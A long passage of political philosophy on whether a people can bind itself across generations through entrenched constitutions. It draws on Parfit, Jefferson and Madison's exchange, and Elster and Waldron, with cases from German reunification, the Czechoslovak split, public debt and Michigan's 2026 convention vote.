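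The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler raised a similar objection to John Locke's theory that memory makes someone the same person. Butler thought that memory presupposes identity, because I can only remember what happened to me. Parfit replies by defining "quasi-memory". I have a quasi-memory if I seem to remember an experience that somebody had, and that experience caused my apparent memory in the right way. This doesn't presuppose that the experience was mine. One could also define a quasi-intention for peoples, as a plan that somebody made and that the living carry out because it was made. This definition wouldn't be circular, but it would also apply to the daughter.

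Shared membership is also too weak a test of whether a people remains the same. A bus on a busy route may not empty between six in the morning and midnight, so a chain of overlapping passengers connects the first riders to the last. Yet nobody would say that the midnight passengers must keep a promise the morning passengers made.

The United States Senate is a more serious example. Voters fill about a third of its seats every two years, so about two thirds carry over, whereas every House seat is up for election at once. The House adopts new rules at the start of each Congress, but the Senate's rules continue, and one of them requires two thirds of the senators voting to end debate on a change to the rules. Senators have often defended this by calling the Senate a continuing body. The overlap explains why there is no obvious day when a new Senate begins. It is harder to see how it gives new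 senators, or old ones who have changed their minds, a reason to accept a rule they could outvote. In 2013 and 2017, simple majorities avoided the two-thirds rule by voting to reinterpret the rules instead of amending them.

### The Russian nobleman

Whether we see one agent or two matters for self-binding even when there is one human body throughout, as a case in Parfit's 1973 essay shows. A young Russian nobleman of the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as only his later self. Years later he asks for her consent.

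Parfit compares this with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, and with Odysseus at the mast. Addiction or extraordinary temptation clouds their judgment, so their pleas don't release anyone. But the Russian is in his right mind, and most of us believe a person in his right mind can always release someone from a promise made to him. If the wife thinks the promise still holds, she must think she made it to someone else, the young man she married, who in a sense no longer exists.

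In the constitutional version of the case, a court takes the wife's place and the living people takes the husband's. If the living people is the same agent that entrenched the rule, and it has considered the matter calmly, it can release the court. If it is a later and different agent, it can't release the court, but then the court is holding it to someone else's wishes. So the court has a reason to refuse the request only when the rule is no longer self-binding.

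A defender could say that the living people has never asked, because a majority in the legislature isn't the people and only an amendment passed under the constitution's own procedure counts as the people's request. This is a fair answer wherever the procedure is a good way of finding out what the people wants. It is less convincing if the procedure lets a small minority block the request for decades, because the husband could then never ask.

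Parfit also finds it plausible that I can bind only my present self, just as I can bind myself but not my neighbour. He allows that it may make sense to believe we inherit our parents' commitments, in which case a later self could inherit those of an earlier one. The living might inherit a constitution in this way, but they would be inheriting a commitment that other people made.

### A river promises nothing

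So far the question has been what makes a people last, but an agent that binds itself must do more than last. The Rhine has lasted for a very long time, yet it cannot make promises. An agent that binds itself must be able to form judgments both when it makes a commitment and when it later has to keep it, and at the later time it must be able to treat the earlier judgment as its own.

Pettit holds that a group acts through a voice that its members accept. If so, the group lasts as an agent only if later members accept what that voice said before they joined, and treat it as their own decision, which they can apply, keep or revoke. A town council does this when it honours a lease that an earlier council signed, and it would still do so if every councillor were replaced on the same day. A group with a rule of succession can therefore remain the same agent without overlapping members, as Alfenus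 saw in the case of the court. The American people does not easily fit this pattern, because the procedures that carry over belong to Congress and the state legislatures, not to the citizens they represent.

Ochoa Espejo (2011) argues in *The Time of Popular Sovereignty* that we can't solve the problems that the idea of the people raises for democratic theory if we think of a people as a collection of individuals. She thinks it is better to see it as a series of events that forms an ongoing process. Replacing members then doesn't threaten the people, because births, deaths and naturalisations are part of the process, as moving water is part of a river. The view also makes it unnecessary to identify exactly who the members were at the founding.

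Treating a people as a process doesn't rule out agency, since a process can include decisions, as a trial includes a verdict. But it makes it harder to give the founding a special place. If the people is the whole series of events, then the ratification of 1788 and last year's elections are all events in that series, and this doesn't explain why an early event should limit later ones. An early ruling in a trial limits what happens later because the rules of court make it binding. Someone who wants an early vote to limit a later one also needs a rule, and a reason for accepting it.

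Citizens also connect themselves to their past by arguing about it. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, told a mostly white audience that the Fourth of July was theirs, not his. In the same speech he argued that the Constitution, properly read, supported liberty. He used the founders' words against his listeners while denying that he had yet been allowed to share in what the founders had won. In 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment made Black Americans born in the country citizens, and their descendants can now choose whether to speak of the founding as part of their own history.

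A people comes closest to being a lasting agent when its living members treat old commitments as theirs to interpret and answer for. Jed Rubenfeld's theory of self-government over time develops this idea for both persons and peoples. But it is the living who make this link with the past. If Black Americans after 1868 had wanted nothing to do with the founders, no fact about 1787 would have shown that they were mistaken about who they were. If the living become one people with the dead by taking up their commitments, then already being one people can't be the reason they must take them up.

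### Germany in 1990

The Basic Law, West Germany's constitution, dates from 1949. A council of delegates from the western states drafted it, and the state parliaments approved it without a referendum. The drafters stated in the preamble that they had also acted for Germans who could not take part. They called it a basic law rather than a constitution because they expected Germany to be reunited. Under Article 146, it would lapse when the German people freely adopted a constitution. Article 79(3) put some principles beyond amendment, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states.

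After East Germany's communist government fell, Germans could unite by writing a new constitution together, or the east could join West Germany under Article 23 of the existing one. East Germany's first freely elected parliament chose to join, and on 3 October 1990 about sixteen million people came under a constitution they had not helped to write.

By Alfenus's test and Aristotle's, the people of the Federal Republic remained the same people when it gained new members at German reunification, because its form of government stayed the same. But East Germans made up roughly one in five of the enlarged population and joined on a single day, and Hume thought that such a large and sudden change would make us hesitate to call a thing the same. Grotius held that when two nations unite, neither loses its rights, because each shares them with the other, as the Sabines and the Romans did when they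 came under one government.

For the east, the answer depends on whether East Germans had become a separate people by 1990. If there had been one German people since before 1949, living under two governments, then reunification brought it back together, and the drafters of the 1949 Basic Law had been acting for absent members of their own people. If the East Germans had become a separate people, that people ended on the day it joined the Federal Republic, by its parliament's choice. It can't have bound itself on that day, because there was no later East German people to bind. Its choice was more like a person's decision to join a club with fixed rules, which can oblige her, but not because she made them.

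In the overlap model, about a third of West German adults in 1990 had been adults when the Basic Law was made forty-one years earlier. The same share of East German adults had been adults in 1949, but on the other side of the border. By 2009, the model has no adults from 1949 left in either part of the country. A voter in Cologne and a voter in Leipzig are now equally far from the drafting of Article 79(3), and it would be strange to claim that one of them bound herself in 1949 and the other didn't. If either is more bound by a choice her own side made, it might be the voter in Leipzig, since the eastern parliament at least had an alternative when it voted.

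### Czechoslovakia in 1993

Czechoslovakia presents the reverse problem. In November 1992 its federal parliament voted to dissolve the country at the end of the year. There was no referendum, although polls suggested that only a minority in either half wanted the split. On 1 January 1993 the country became two states, each with a constitution it had adopted within the previous few months.

When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, almost every adult in both new states had been a Czechoslovak citizen the day before. Measured by members, each new people's link to the old one was as strong as it could be. But the Czechs and the Slovaks were now two peoples, and two things can't both be numerically the same as one earlier thing. *Reasons and Persons* deals with the corresponding problem for persons by requiring that continuity not take a "branching" form. By that rule, neither people is the old one,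 and whether the Czechs are still the people of 1992 depends on what happened in Slovakia. If Slovakia had been destroyed, the Czechs might have carried on as the Czechoslovak people, much reduced. Parfit accepts odd results of this kind for persons and concludes that what matters is the underlying relation rather than identity. That relation can hold between one earlier person and two later ones.

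On another account, there were two peoples all along. From 1969 the country was a federation of a Czech and a Slovak republic, and many Slovaks had never accepted that they belonged to a single Czechoslovak nation. If so, two peoples gave up a shared state, and neither branched. We know who the citizens were, which offices they had and how they voted, and these facts fit both accounts, as Parfit would lead us to expect. But this is a serious problem for the self-binding defence, which depends on a definite answer to who made the rule.

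The Czech and Slovak republics kept most of Czechoslovakia's ordinary law in force, so judges in Prague and Bratislava went on applying its statutes after the Czechoslovak people, if there had been one, was gone. A law can therefore stay in force after the people that made it no longer exists, if the new authorities adopt it.

### Why debts outlive regimes

Those who believe that a people persists across generations often point to public debt. If Americans today must repay what the Treasury borrowed before they were born, it seems they must be the same people that borrowed it.

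Aristotle reports that when a democracy replaces a tyranny, some people refuse to honour the old contracts, saying that the tyrant made them and not the city. He argues that a new form of government makes a new city, but leaves whether it should honour the contracts for another occasion. Grotius reads him as setting aside whether the new regime should pay, and himself holds that a republic that becomes a monarchy still owes what it borrowed, since it is the same people with the same rights.

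Governments have mostly accepted, at least in principle, that a nation still owes its old debts after its government and members have changed. In June 1789, French deputies named themselves the National Assembly and on the same day placed the state's creditors under the protection of the nation, though eight years later a government short of money in effect wrote off two thirds of the debt. In October 2010, Germany made a last payment on bonds from the 1920s and 1930 that had helped to finance its reparations for the First World War. The country had gone through dictatorship, occupation, division and reunification since the bonds were sold, and anyone who was twenty when the first ones went on sale would have been 106.

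There are good reasons for a state's debts to survive a revolution, whether or not a people is one agent. Few would lend to a state for thirty years if a revolution could cancel the debt, and citizens who keep the roads and railways that the loans paid for can't easily object to repaying them. Besides, the state borrowed the money, not the people. A railway company pays its old bonds after all its shareholders have sold out, and nobody takes this as evidence that the shareholders of 1950 and those of today are one agent.

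Debts also pass to someone who is clearly not the borrower. When a man dies, his estate pays his creditors before his heirs receive anything. When Czechoslovakia split, the Czech Republic and Slovakia divided its property and debts, mostly two to one, roughly in proportion to their populations. Grotius requires a fair division when a nation splits and doesn't keep its property in common, and he holds that several sovereign powers have then replaced one. He argues that a people must pay its debts because it is still the same people. But a duty to pay doesn't show that a people is the same, since by his own account a successor can have duties without being the same people.

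A debt has a creditor, who gave something for it and can insist on payment. The German government couldn't have cancelled its bonds by deciding, however calmly and rationally, that it no longer wished to pay. If a people binds only itself, there is no creditor, and it is hard to say who could refuse to release it.

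## Jefferson's claim that each generation is a separate nation

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson was the American minister in Paris, where French deputies were drafting a constitution and trying to deal with the monarchy's debts. In his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* of 6 September, he asked whether "one generation of men has a right to bind another" and answered that it does not. He concluded that laws, constitutions and even debts lapse with the generation that made them. If he was right, the Americans of 1788 and those of today are separate agents, and the self-binding defence fails because the agent that made the rule no longer exists.

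### From land to laws

Jefferson starts from a principle he takes to be self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct, a concept from Roman law, is the right to use a thing and take what it yields without owning it or using it up. Someone with the usufruct of an orchard may pick the apples but may not sell the trees for timber. Jefferson adds that the dead have no powers or rights over the earth.

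He then considers a single landowner, whose land returns to society when he dies. Society's rules may pass it to his children or to a creditor, but they receive it under those rules, not through any natural right of the dead man to dispose of it. So nobody has a natural right to make his successors pay his debts. If he did, he could spend several generations' income in his own lifetime, and the land would then belong to the dead. Jefferson thinks the same holds for a whole society, because its rights are only the sum of its members' rights.

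Jefferson accepts that a society's law can make an heir pay his father's debts. But he argues that only the law of nature governs relations between whole generations, and by that law "one generation is to another as one independant nation to another". He imagines that Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much in Genoa that the interest would take up all the rents of France. He denies that the living French would have to hand their country over to the Genoese, because nature gives them the same right to the soil that their ancestors had.

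Jefferson also extends his argument to laws. He reasons that government deals with persons and property, and the living are masters of both. In his view, a constitution exists by the will of the people who made it, so it ends when they do.

The weak point in Jefferson's argument is the claim that a society has no rights beyond those of its individual members. A town council must honour leases granted by earlier councils, though no councillor alone could bind her successors, and a people might have a similar power if it is a group agent. Jefferson could reply that a council gets its power from the law of the land and that a people is not subject to any such law. But this doesn't show that a people can't be a lasting agent.

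### Nineteen years

Jefferson imagines a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and die together 34 years later. Their acts would expire when they died, so at 21 they could borrow for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Because real generations overlap, he lets an act last until a majority of the people who were adults at its date have died.

To find out how long this takes, he uses a table by the French naturalist Buffon that gives the ages at which 23,994 people died. He supposes a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and die at those ages.

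| Jefferson's imaginary society | |
|---|---|
| People of all ages | 617,703 |
| People who turn 21 each year | 10,675 |
| People over 21 | 348,417 |
| Time until half of everyone now alive has died | 24 years 8 months |
| Time until half of those now 21 or over have died | 18 years 8 months |

He rounds the last figure to 19 and concludes that every constitution and law "naturally expires" after 19 years, and that anyone who enforces it longer does so by force and not by right. He hoped that the French would write a 19-year limit on public debt into their constitution, because lenders would then be more careful and governments would find it harder to pay for wars. He also suggested that American copyrights should last 19 years instead of 14, to get people used to the number.

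Jefferson's figure of nineteen years depends on how long people live, and the overlap model gives thirty. More seriously, Jefferson counts every adult alive when a law passed as if they had all wanted it. If 60 per cent of adults voted for it, with the same share at every age, then in the overlap model its surviving supporters make up only half of all adults after ten years. If only 51 per cent voted for it, they fall to half after about fourteen months. So if a law's authority comes from the will of a living majority, nineteen years is usually too long.

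### Is silence consent?

Jefferson expected the objection that later generations consent to any law they leave in place, since they are free to repeal it. He replies that offering repeal as a substitute for expiry already concedes the right he is claiming. He also thinks repeal would be as good as expiry only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, which he says is true of no actual government. The people can't assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture the public councils, and bribery and private interests corrupt them. When a law expires, its supporters have to win a vote to keep it, but when a law has no end date, its opponents have to win a vote to remove it. This reply is most persuasive against entrenched law, where the opponents need much more than a majority.

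Jefferson believed that nobody in Europe or America had raised the question before, but the American writer Noah Webster had compared posterity to a foreign nation in 1787. *The Moment and the Millennium* (Rubenfeld, 1998) notes Webster's comparison and places Jefferson among several writers of the time with similar views. The pamphleteer Thomas Paine wrote in *Rights of Man* (1791) that every generation must be as free to act for itself as those before it, and historians disagree about whether he influenced Jefferson or Jefferson influenced him. The French mathematician and politician Condorcet held that constitutional laws should last no longer than a generation. Tremmel quotes a French constitutional text of 1793 declaring that one generation may not subject future generations to its laws. The revolutionary government set that constitution aside during the Terror, and a more conservative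 one replaced it in 1795.

Rousseau had gone further in an early manuscript of *The Social Contract*, where he wrote that the will directing the state must be that of the present moment, not of a past time. He thought that the people lasts but that its past will does not bind it. Jefferson thought that a past will could bind the people, but only while most of those who shared it are alive. Rousseau's view rules out a law that binds the people against its present will for nineteen years. Jefferson allowed such a law, so he needed to explain why it may bind them.

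### Madison's reply

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* on 4 February 1790. He called the idea a great one but objected to applying it to three kinds of public act: constitutions, laws that a legislature can't revoke at will (such as a promise to repay a loan), and ordinary laws.

Madison's objections to having constitutions expire each generation are practical. A government remade so often would never gain the respect that comes with age, which he thought helped even the most rational government. Each revision would stir up factions. And if citizens couldn't agree on a new constitution before the old one expired, they would have no government.

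Madison objects in principle to Jefferson's view of debts. He argues that nature gives the living a claim only to the earth in its natural state, so if they benefit from improvements that the dead made, they owe something for them. A war to repel an invader also protects people not yet born, and Madison thought that Americans had taken on their existing debt mainly for the sake of posterity. Nineteen years might not be enough to repay such debts. He requires only that a generation not pass on more burdens than benefits. Jefferson's example of a loan that one generation spends on eating and drinking would fail this test.

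Madison's rule, like the other reasons for honouring old debts, doesn't depend on the generations being one agent. If a man repairs a wall he shares with his neighbour, she may owe him part of the cost, even though she is a different person and never asked for the repair. So Madison could accept that generations are like independent nations and still hold that some debts pass from one to the next.

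Ordinary laws raise a different difficulty, because most property rights depend on them. If those laws all lapsed on a fixed date, Madison expected a violent struggle between people who wanted their old rights back and people who wanted property redistributed. He also expected property to lose value as the date approached, and people to have less reason to work steadily. Jefferson had argued that obstacles to repeal let a minority keep a bad law in force. Madison replied that if laws expired, the same obstacles would let a minority destroy a good one. The American federal budget shows this risk on a small scale, since much of the authority to spend runs out every year and government offices close when Congress can't agree to renew it.

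Madison then asks why a majority can bind a minority. He thinks majority rule comes from an agreement people make for convenience, not from a law of nature, and that they could have agreed to require a larger share of the votes. Before any such agreement, only a unanimous decision could bind everyone. So majority votes bind a person who comes of age only if she has assented to majority rule, and hardly anyone does so expressly. If tacit assent didn't count, then whenever new members came of age, either everyone would have to agree to every law again or the new members would have to accept majority rule expressly. In Jefferson's imaginary society this would happen every day, because about 29 people turn 21 daily.

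The appeal to tacit assent is a strong reply to Jefferson because he relies on majority rule throughout. He needs tacit assent for his laws to bind newcomers during the first nineteen years, so he has to explain why it stops working in the twentieth.

But tacit assent doesn't justify every old law. Tremmel imagines a constitution that only a 75 per cent majority of voters can change, and a clause that between 67 and 74 per cent of them have opposed for a hundred years. The clause survives, but it would be false to say that the people tacitly consents to it. Madison could agree, since he infers assent only where nobody has expressed dissent. So his doctrine supports old laws that few people mind, but not an entrenched clause that most people have long wanted to remove.

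### Why should a generation last longer than a nation?

Jefferson says that a nation's will in 1789 can't bind it in 1809, because by then a new generation has replaced the old one. Rubenfeld finds a problem in this theory when a majority passes a law on Monday and changes its mind on Tuesday. He asks what sort of lasting self a generation has, if its will on Monday can bind it on Tuesday, or for nineteen years.

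This is a parity argument, meaning that two cases that seem alike should be treated the same way. If a group can have a self that outlasts its will at any one moment, Jefferson has to explain why a nation's self can't last two centuries. If no group can, then a law should lose its authority as soon as most people stop wanting it. Rubenfeld thinks nobody could govern that way, because a law meant to hold only at the moment it was made would be an act of will or force, not a law. He takes this as one reason to look for a theory in which self-government takes time.

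Jefferson could answer that he lets the living govern themselves as they please, so a majority can repeal a law the day after it passes, and nineteen years is only the outer limit. That works where a bare majority can repeal a law immediately. But Jefferson himself insists that majorities often can't get what they want, and this is as true in a law's second year as in its twentieth. A majority that wants to repeal a two-year-old law but can't is governed by a past will, and on his theory the law is still valid for another seventeen years.

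Jefferson might also say that after ten years most of the adults who made a law are still alive, so they are being held to their own decision, whereas after fifty years most of them are dead. This is a real difference between a generation and a nation. Setting the cut-off at the point when half have died is somewhat arbitrary, but so is a voting age of 18, and we have to draw such lines somewhere.

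But the reply depends on what "generation" means. If it means the particular people who were adults in 1789, the group keeps its identity until its last member dies, but its decisions bind outsiders almost at once, since about three in every hundred adults in Jefferson's society had come of age within the past year. If it means whoever is an adult at the time, its membership changes daily, as a nation's does. Even if the members stayed the same, it wouldn't follow that their earlier decision should outrank their later one. A generation that has calmly changed its mind seems entitled to release itself, as most of us think the Russian nobleman could release his wife from her promise.

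A more radical reply is that only individuals can bind themselves. On this view, neither the nation nor the generation has a self, and a law has authority only over the people who agreed to it. This view fits Jefferson's claim that the rights of a society are the sum of its members' rights. It also avoids the parity argument, because it treats generations and nations alike.

If people could be bound only by their own consent, a law would bind those who voted for it, but not those who voted against it or came of age later. Neighbours would live under different laws, depending on how they had voted and when they were born. Jefferson's nineteen-year limit would disappear, because a law would lapse for each supporter separately, when he died or perhaps when he changed his mind. Mutual promises could make a law last a little longer, since a man who has promised his neighbours to obey can't release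 himself. But then each neighbour could hold him to it, so changing a law would take the consent of everyone who had promised, which would entrench laws more heavily than Article V entrenches the Constitution. The promises still wouldn't bind anyone who hadn't made them.

If only individuals can bind themselves, ordinary government depends on Madison's tacit assent or some other reason for newcomers to obey. That reason would not obviously expire after nineteen years, so Jefferson's theory of expiry fails. But the defence of entrenchment as self-binding fails too, because the founders could have bound only themselves, each individually.

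The parity argument therefore weakens Jefferson's position while giving his opponents little support. He needs a reason to treat a generation as a lasting agent and a nation as a mere series of strangers. But someone could accept the parity and conclude that neither is a lasting agent.

### Revision at fixed intervals

A country can give each generation a say in its constitution without claiming that a generation is an agent. Tremmel treats generations simply as cohorts, sets of people born around the same time. He rejects constitutions that expire, because they might leave a country with none, and proposes that a reform commission review the constitution about every 25 years. The commission would suggest changes to single clauses and leave the rest in force. Citizens could still amend the constitution in the usual way between reviews.

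Tremmel bases the interval on what he calls the generational change point, when there are as many voters who came of age after the constitution was made as surviving voters from that time. In Jefferson's society, where the population stays the same size, this happens when half of the original adults have died. In a growing country it happens sooner. Tremmel uses 25 years as a reasonable round figure instead of calculating the interval for each country.

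He thinks that people tend to stay with existing arrangements without examining them, so reformers need a regular opportunity to win over those who would support a change but have never thought much about it. He contrasts the 27 amendments to the American constitution with some 200 changes to the Norwegian one since 1814, and sees no evidence that Americans want change any less than Norwegians do. He also cites a study by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton of 935 national constitutions, which found that flexible ones tend to last longer. This could partly be because settled countries find it easier both to amend a constitution and to keep it.

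Tremmel would leave the amendment rules as they are, so in the United States thirteen states could block a commission's proposals just as they can block any other amendment. Commissions would help where a majority isn't paying attention, but Jefferson mostly complained about majorities that know what they want and can't get it.

Some American states go further in one respect, because their constitutions require them to ask voters at fixed intervals whether to hold a convention. Tremmel, relying on a count published in 2009, puts the number at fourteen. Eight ask every twenty years, four every ten, one every sixteen and one every nine. He also reports figures R. J. Martineau compiled in 1970, by which time voters had answered such questions 72 times and said yes 29 times, but only 21 conventions had met. Politicians in office had prevented the other eight, the kind of obstruction Jefferson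 had in mind.

### Michigan's vote in 2026

Michigan voters decide every sixteen years whether to call a constitutional convention. The state's present constitution dates from 1963, and voters rejected a convention in 1978, 1994 and 2010, with 66.6 per cent against in 2010, according to The Arab American News' *Two statewide proposals head to Michigan's November ballot* (2026). They rejected one for a fourth time on 3 November 2026. With 16 per cent of the votes counted, 75.6 per cent were against, according to WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026). The state's election board certified the results on 23 November, according to CBS News' *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies midterm election results* (2026).

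Hardly any of these voters had helped adopt the constitution, since the voting age in 1963 was 21 and anyone who had voted on it was at least 84 by November 2026. Does the 2026 vote make the constitution theirs?

Voting against a convention makes Michigan's voters far more responsible for their 1963 constitution than silence would. Calling a convention and approving its draft each take only a bare majority, so if most voters had wanted to start again, no rule made in 1963 would have stopped them. They are much like a legislature that could repeal an old statute and decides not to.

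But voters can reject a convention without approving of the constitution. The ballot asked whether elected delegates should meet in 2027 to draft "a general revision" (CBS News, *Michigan Proposal 1 asks whether voters want a state constitutional convention*, 2026). Opponents warned that lobbyists might use a convention to undo amendments that voters had already passed, and the state expected to spend about $10.2 million. Someone who dislikes several clauses could reasonably vote no for either reason. The vote shows that most voters preferred the existing text to an unknown replacement and the trouble of getting one, but it doesn't show what they think of any particular clause.

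We could say that the people of Michigan, one agent since 1963, confirmed their earlier decision, or that today's voters took over a rule that other people had made. The result fits both descriptions equally well, and either way the vote makes the electorate of 2026 responsible for the rule. So regular votes can answer much of Jefferson's complaint by giving the living a decision of their own, but they don't show that the living had already made one.

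Not everyone took over the rule willingly. A poll on 1 October found 51 per cent of voters opposed to a convention and 26 per cent in favour, according to CBS News' *Michigan voters oppose constitutional convention by nearly 2 to 1*. Support was highest, at 45 per cent, among voters aged 18 to 29. One poll is thin evidence about a single age group, but if it is roughly right, older living voters, not the dead, outvoted many of the youngest. A Michigander who was seventeen on the day of the vote had no say and will be thirty-three when the question returns in 2042.

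## Elster's and Waldron's doubts about the Ulysses comparison

Spinoza thought that fundamental laws could bind a king as Ulysses' order bound Ulysses, because they were the king's own decrees. In the passage Elster quotes, Spinoza points out that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods, yet even the kings couldn't repeal a law once it was in place (he cites Daniel 6). He adds that kings usually tell their judges to treat everyone alike, and to disobey even the king if "by some odd mischance" he orders something illegal.

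These examples fit the comparison less well than Spinoza thought. He says himself that no king takes office without explicit terms. Others must have helped set those terms, so calling them the king's own decrees makes a limit that others placed on him look like one he chose. In Daniel 6, King Darius signs a decree that for thirty days nobody may pray to anyone but him. His officials have suggested it to trap Daniel, their rival. When Daniel goes on praying to his God, Darius realises what he has done and tries until sunset to save him, but the officials remind him that he can't change the law, and Daniel is thrown to the lions. Unlike Ulysses, Darius was foolish when he bound himself and sees clearly only afterwards, and the officials who hold him to his word are not loyal to him as Ulysses' crew was.

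Darius was one man throughout, so his trouble had nothing to do with persistence. Likewise, even if Jefferson was wrong and the Americans of 1788 and of today are one agent, that agent may not have bound itself, or may have no good reason to stay bound. Elster and Waldron both raise doubts of this kind. Both assume, like the people they criticise, that a real commitment must be self-imposed. Rothwell (2025) rejects that assumption in *Ulysses Rebound*.

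### What Elster means by precommitment

In *Ulises revisitado*, an essay that predates *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster treats precommitment as a way of being rational over time. At time 1 someone wants to do A at time 2, but predicts that he will do B unless something stops him, so he takes steps at time 1 to stop himself. Elster's first book on the subject, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), added that these steps must start a causal process in the outside world, so flushing one's cigarettes down the toilet counts as precommitment but privately resolving to give up smoking does not.

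People bind themselves in several ways. Ulysses made it physically impossible to swim to the Sirens. A clinic in Denver let cocaine addicts attach a penalty to relapse. Each patient could write a letter confessing to drug use, leave it with the clinic and submit to random tests, and the clinic would post the letter if a test found cocaine. One doctor addressed his to the state board of medical examiners and asked it to revoke his licence. Other devices only impose a delay. Americans used to join Christmas clubs, which paid little or no interest, because the clubs didn't let them withdraw their savings until late November. Elster finds that constitutions also use delay, and that they add larger majorities and the separation of powers.

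In the 1979 book, Elster suggested that some democratic institutions could be understood in the same way. For example, voters who hold periodic elections and can't recall their representatives at will might be protecting themselves against their own impulsiveness. He later called this a mistake, because no electorate has ever bound itself in this way. Voters probably can't recall politicians between elections because politicians want it that way.

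His mistake was to infer why an institution exists from what it does. Fixed terms may well protect voters from their own changes of mood, but it doesn't follow that voters adopted them for that reason. The self-binding defence requires that they did, because it appeals to something the people did. A rule that restrains the living in ways that are good for them has that in its favour, but it would have the same merit if a foreign conqueror had written it.

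### Binding rivals and successors

Elster warned in 1979 that the idea of a society binding "itself" was questionable. He now thinks he still took the idea too seriously, because it is easy to go wrong by treating a collectivity as a very large individual. He credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip with the comment that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. Elster considers this too extreme, but closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making.

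His main example is the French constitution of 1791. In July 1789 Louis XVI gathered troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was sitting, and in September he summoned another regiment from Flanders. Crowds in Paris rose both times, and the assembly won. It then used the constitution to bind its opponent, barring the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless the legislature requested or allowed it. The king had no part in this decision, and his veto under the new constitution covered laws but not the constitution itself.

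Elster also imagines a case that looks more like self-binding. Delegates vote by simple majority to protect certain property rights, and to let later legislatures remove the protection only by a two-thirds vote. He gives three reasons why this need not be self-binding. First, the majority has bound the minority, though the deputy Sieyès may have thought otherwise, since he held that a majority's view, once expressed, is the general will. In keeping with this, the French assembly recorded no vote totals. Second, if only some adults can vote, the delegates may represent a minority that expects the vote to be extended and wants to restrain future voters. Third, even if everyone can vote, the 51 per cent of delegates who favour property may fear that opinion is turning against them, and use their slim majority so that their opponents will later need 67 per cent.

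If the people is one lasting agent, some of these doubts no longer matter. Later voters belong to the agent that made the rule, so the agent is restraining itself. Members of a group that has accepted majority rule also have no serious complaint about being outvoted. When a club votes 51 to 49 to sell its minibus, the club as a whole has decided to sell it. But if 51 members entrench their view because they expect to lose the next vote, they are using the club's procedure to keep the club from changing its mind.

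One person can do something similar. A man who feels generous only at Christmas might sign away his savings on Christmas Day, knowing that by January he would refuse. He is binding himself, but we would still want to know whether his Christmas mood or his January mood is a better guide to what he thinks, and we can't decide that by pointing out that both are his.

Elster does think that some constitution-makers bind themselves. He cites Hungary, where in 1989 and 1990 the constituent assembly created a constitutional court that could strike down parliament's own laws. Seip might have replied that much of this was settled in October 1989, by a parliament that had sat since 1985 under communist rule and faced free elections within months. Members who expected to lose had good reason to want a court that would restrain the winners.

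### A ship without a mast

Ulysses couldn't break the ropes that bound him, but Elster argues that most constitutions only make change difficult, and that even an unamendable clause can't stop people from acting outside the constitution. A man who inherits a fortune can bind himself by putting it in a certificate that he can't cash for a year, because the bank is outside his control. Nothing outside a society can bind it in this way, except international bodies with real power over it, such as the International Monetary Fund.

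In Poland, for example, a statute required a two-thirds majority in parliament to overturn decisions of the constitutional court. But a simple majority could change the statute, so the limit had no real force. Hungary's court had better protection, since weakening it took two thirds of a single-chamber parliament. In 2010 one party alliance won that many seats with about 53 per cent of the list vote. Within the year it had taken most tax and budget laws out of the court's reach, and in 2011 it passed a new constitution.

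Binding a people too tightly can also do harm. Elster quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848 and thought it less dangerous to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government last for ever. Tocqueville compared the French to lunatics who should not be tied up because the restraint might enrage them.

A people would find it harder to bind itself if it were one agent, because the more a society resembles a single agent, the fewer separate people there are to enforce limits on it. Someone who hides cigarettes from herself knows where they are, and a friend can help because he is somebody else. Similarly, when a president obeys a limit, he does so largely because judges, generals and rival politicians have wills of their own. This is why Elster finds no counterpart to the separation of powers in an individual.

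However, a restraint can be worth having even if it can be broken. The doctor in Denver, for example, could still take cocaine. A constitution that makes a bad decision slower and harder does what most devices for binding oneself do, so Elster keeps a looser sense of self-binding in which constitutions can qualify. This objection mainly shows that the mast was a poor image, not that a people can't restrain itself at all.

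### The friend with the car keys

Waldron (1998), in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, asks what sort of thing is doing the restraining. In one of his examples, a drinker gives her car keys to a friend at the start of a party and tells him not to return them when she asks for them at midnight. When he refuses, he is carrying out her decision. Like a time lock on a drinks cabinet, he does not substitute his judgment for hers.

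Now suppose she tells him to give back the keys if he thinks she is fit to drive. She may be wise to do so, but at midnight the decision will be his. According to Kis, Waldron thinks that constitutional courts are like him in this second case. Ulysses gave his crew a definite order, but a clause that guarantees equal protection of the laws is an abstract principle. Judges have to decide what it requires in cases its drafters never considered and on which citizens disagree. Elsewhere Waldron observes that if a people voted for a dictatorship, democratic principles might be a reason to let it have one, but the dictatorship wouldn't be democratic.

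This objection doesn't depend on whether a people persists. The drinker is the same woman at eight o'clock and at midnight, but if she has handed the decision to her friend, she is no longer making it. The objection applies much less to clauses that take little judgment to apply, such as the rule that each American state has two senators, which works like an exact order. Nor is it an objection to entrenchment itself, which doesn't require judicial review. The Dutch constitution is hard to amend, yet the Netherlands has long barred its courts from striking down acts of parliament for violating it.

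Kis replies that if handing decisions to people who use their own judgment is incompatible with self-government, then so is electing a parliament. Members of parliament are supposed to vote according to their own convictions, and voters can't give them binding orders. Rousseau accepted this conclusion about parliaments, but Waldron doesn't, so he needs some other account of how people can govern themselves through the judgment of others.

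Kis argues that voters can let others make decisions and still govern themselves by keeping control afterwards. Voters can remove representatives at the next election. They can't remove judges, but a legislature can overrule a judgment by amending the constitution, or revise the rejected law and try again. We accept such arrangements in ordinary life. A woman who expects to be delirious after an operation may ask her sister to make decisions for her, and if she can take back that power when she recovers, she hasn't given up running her life.

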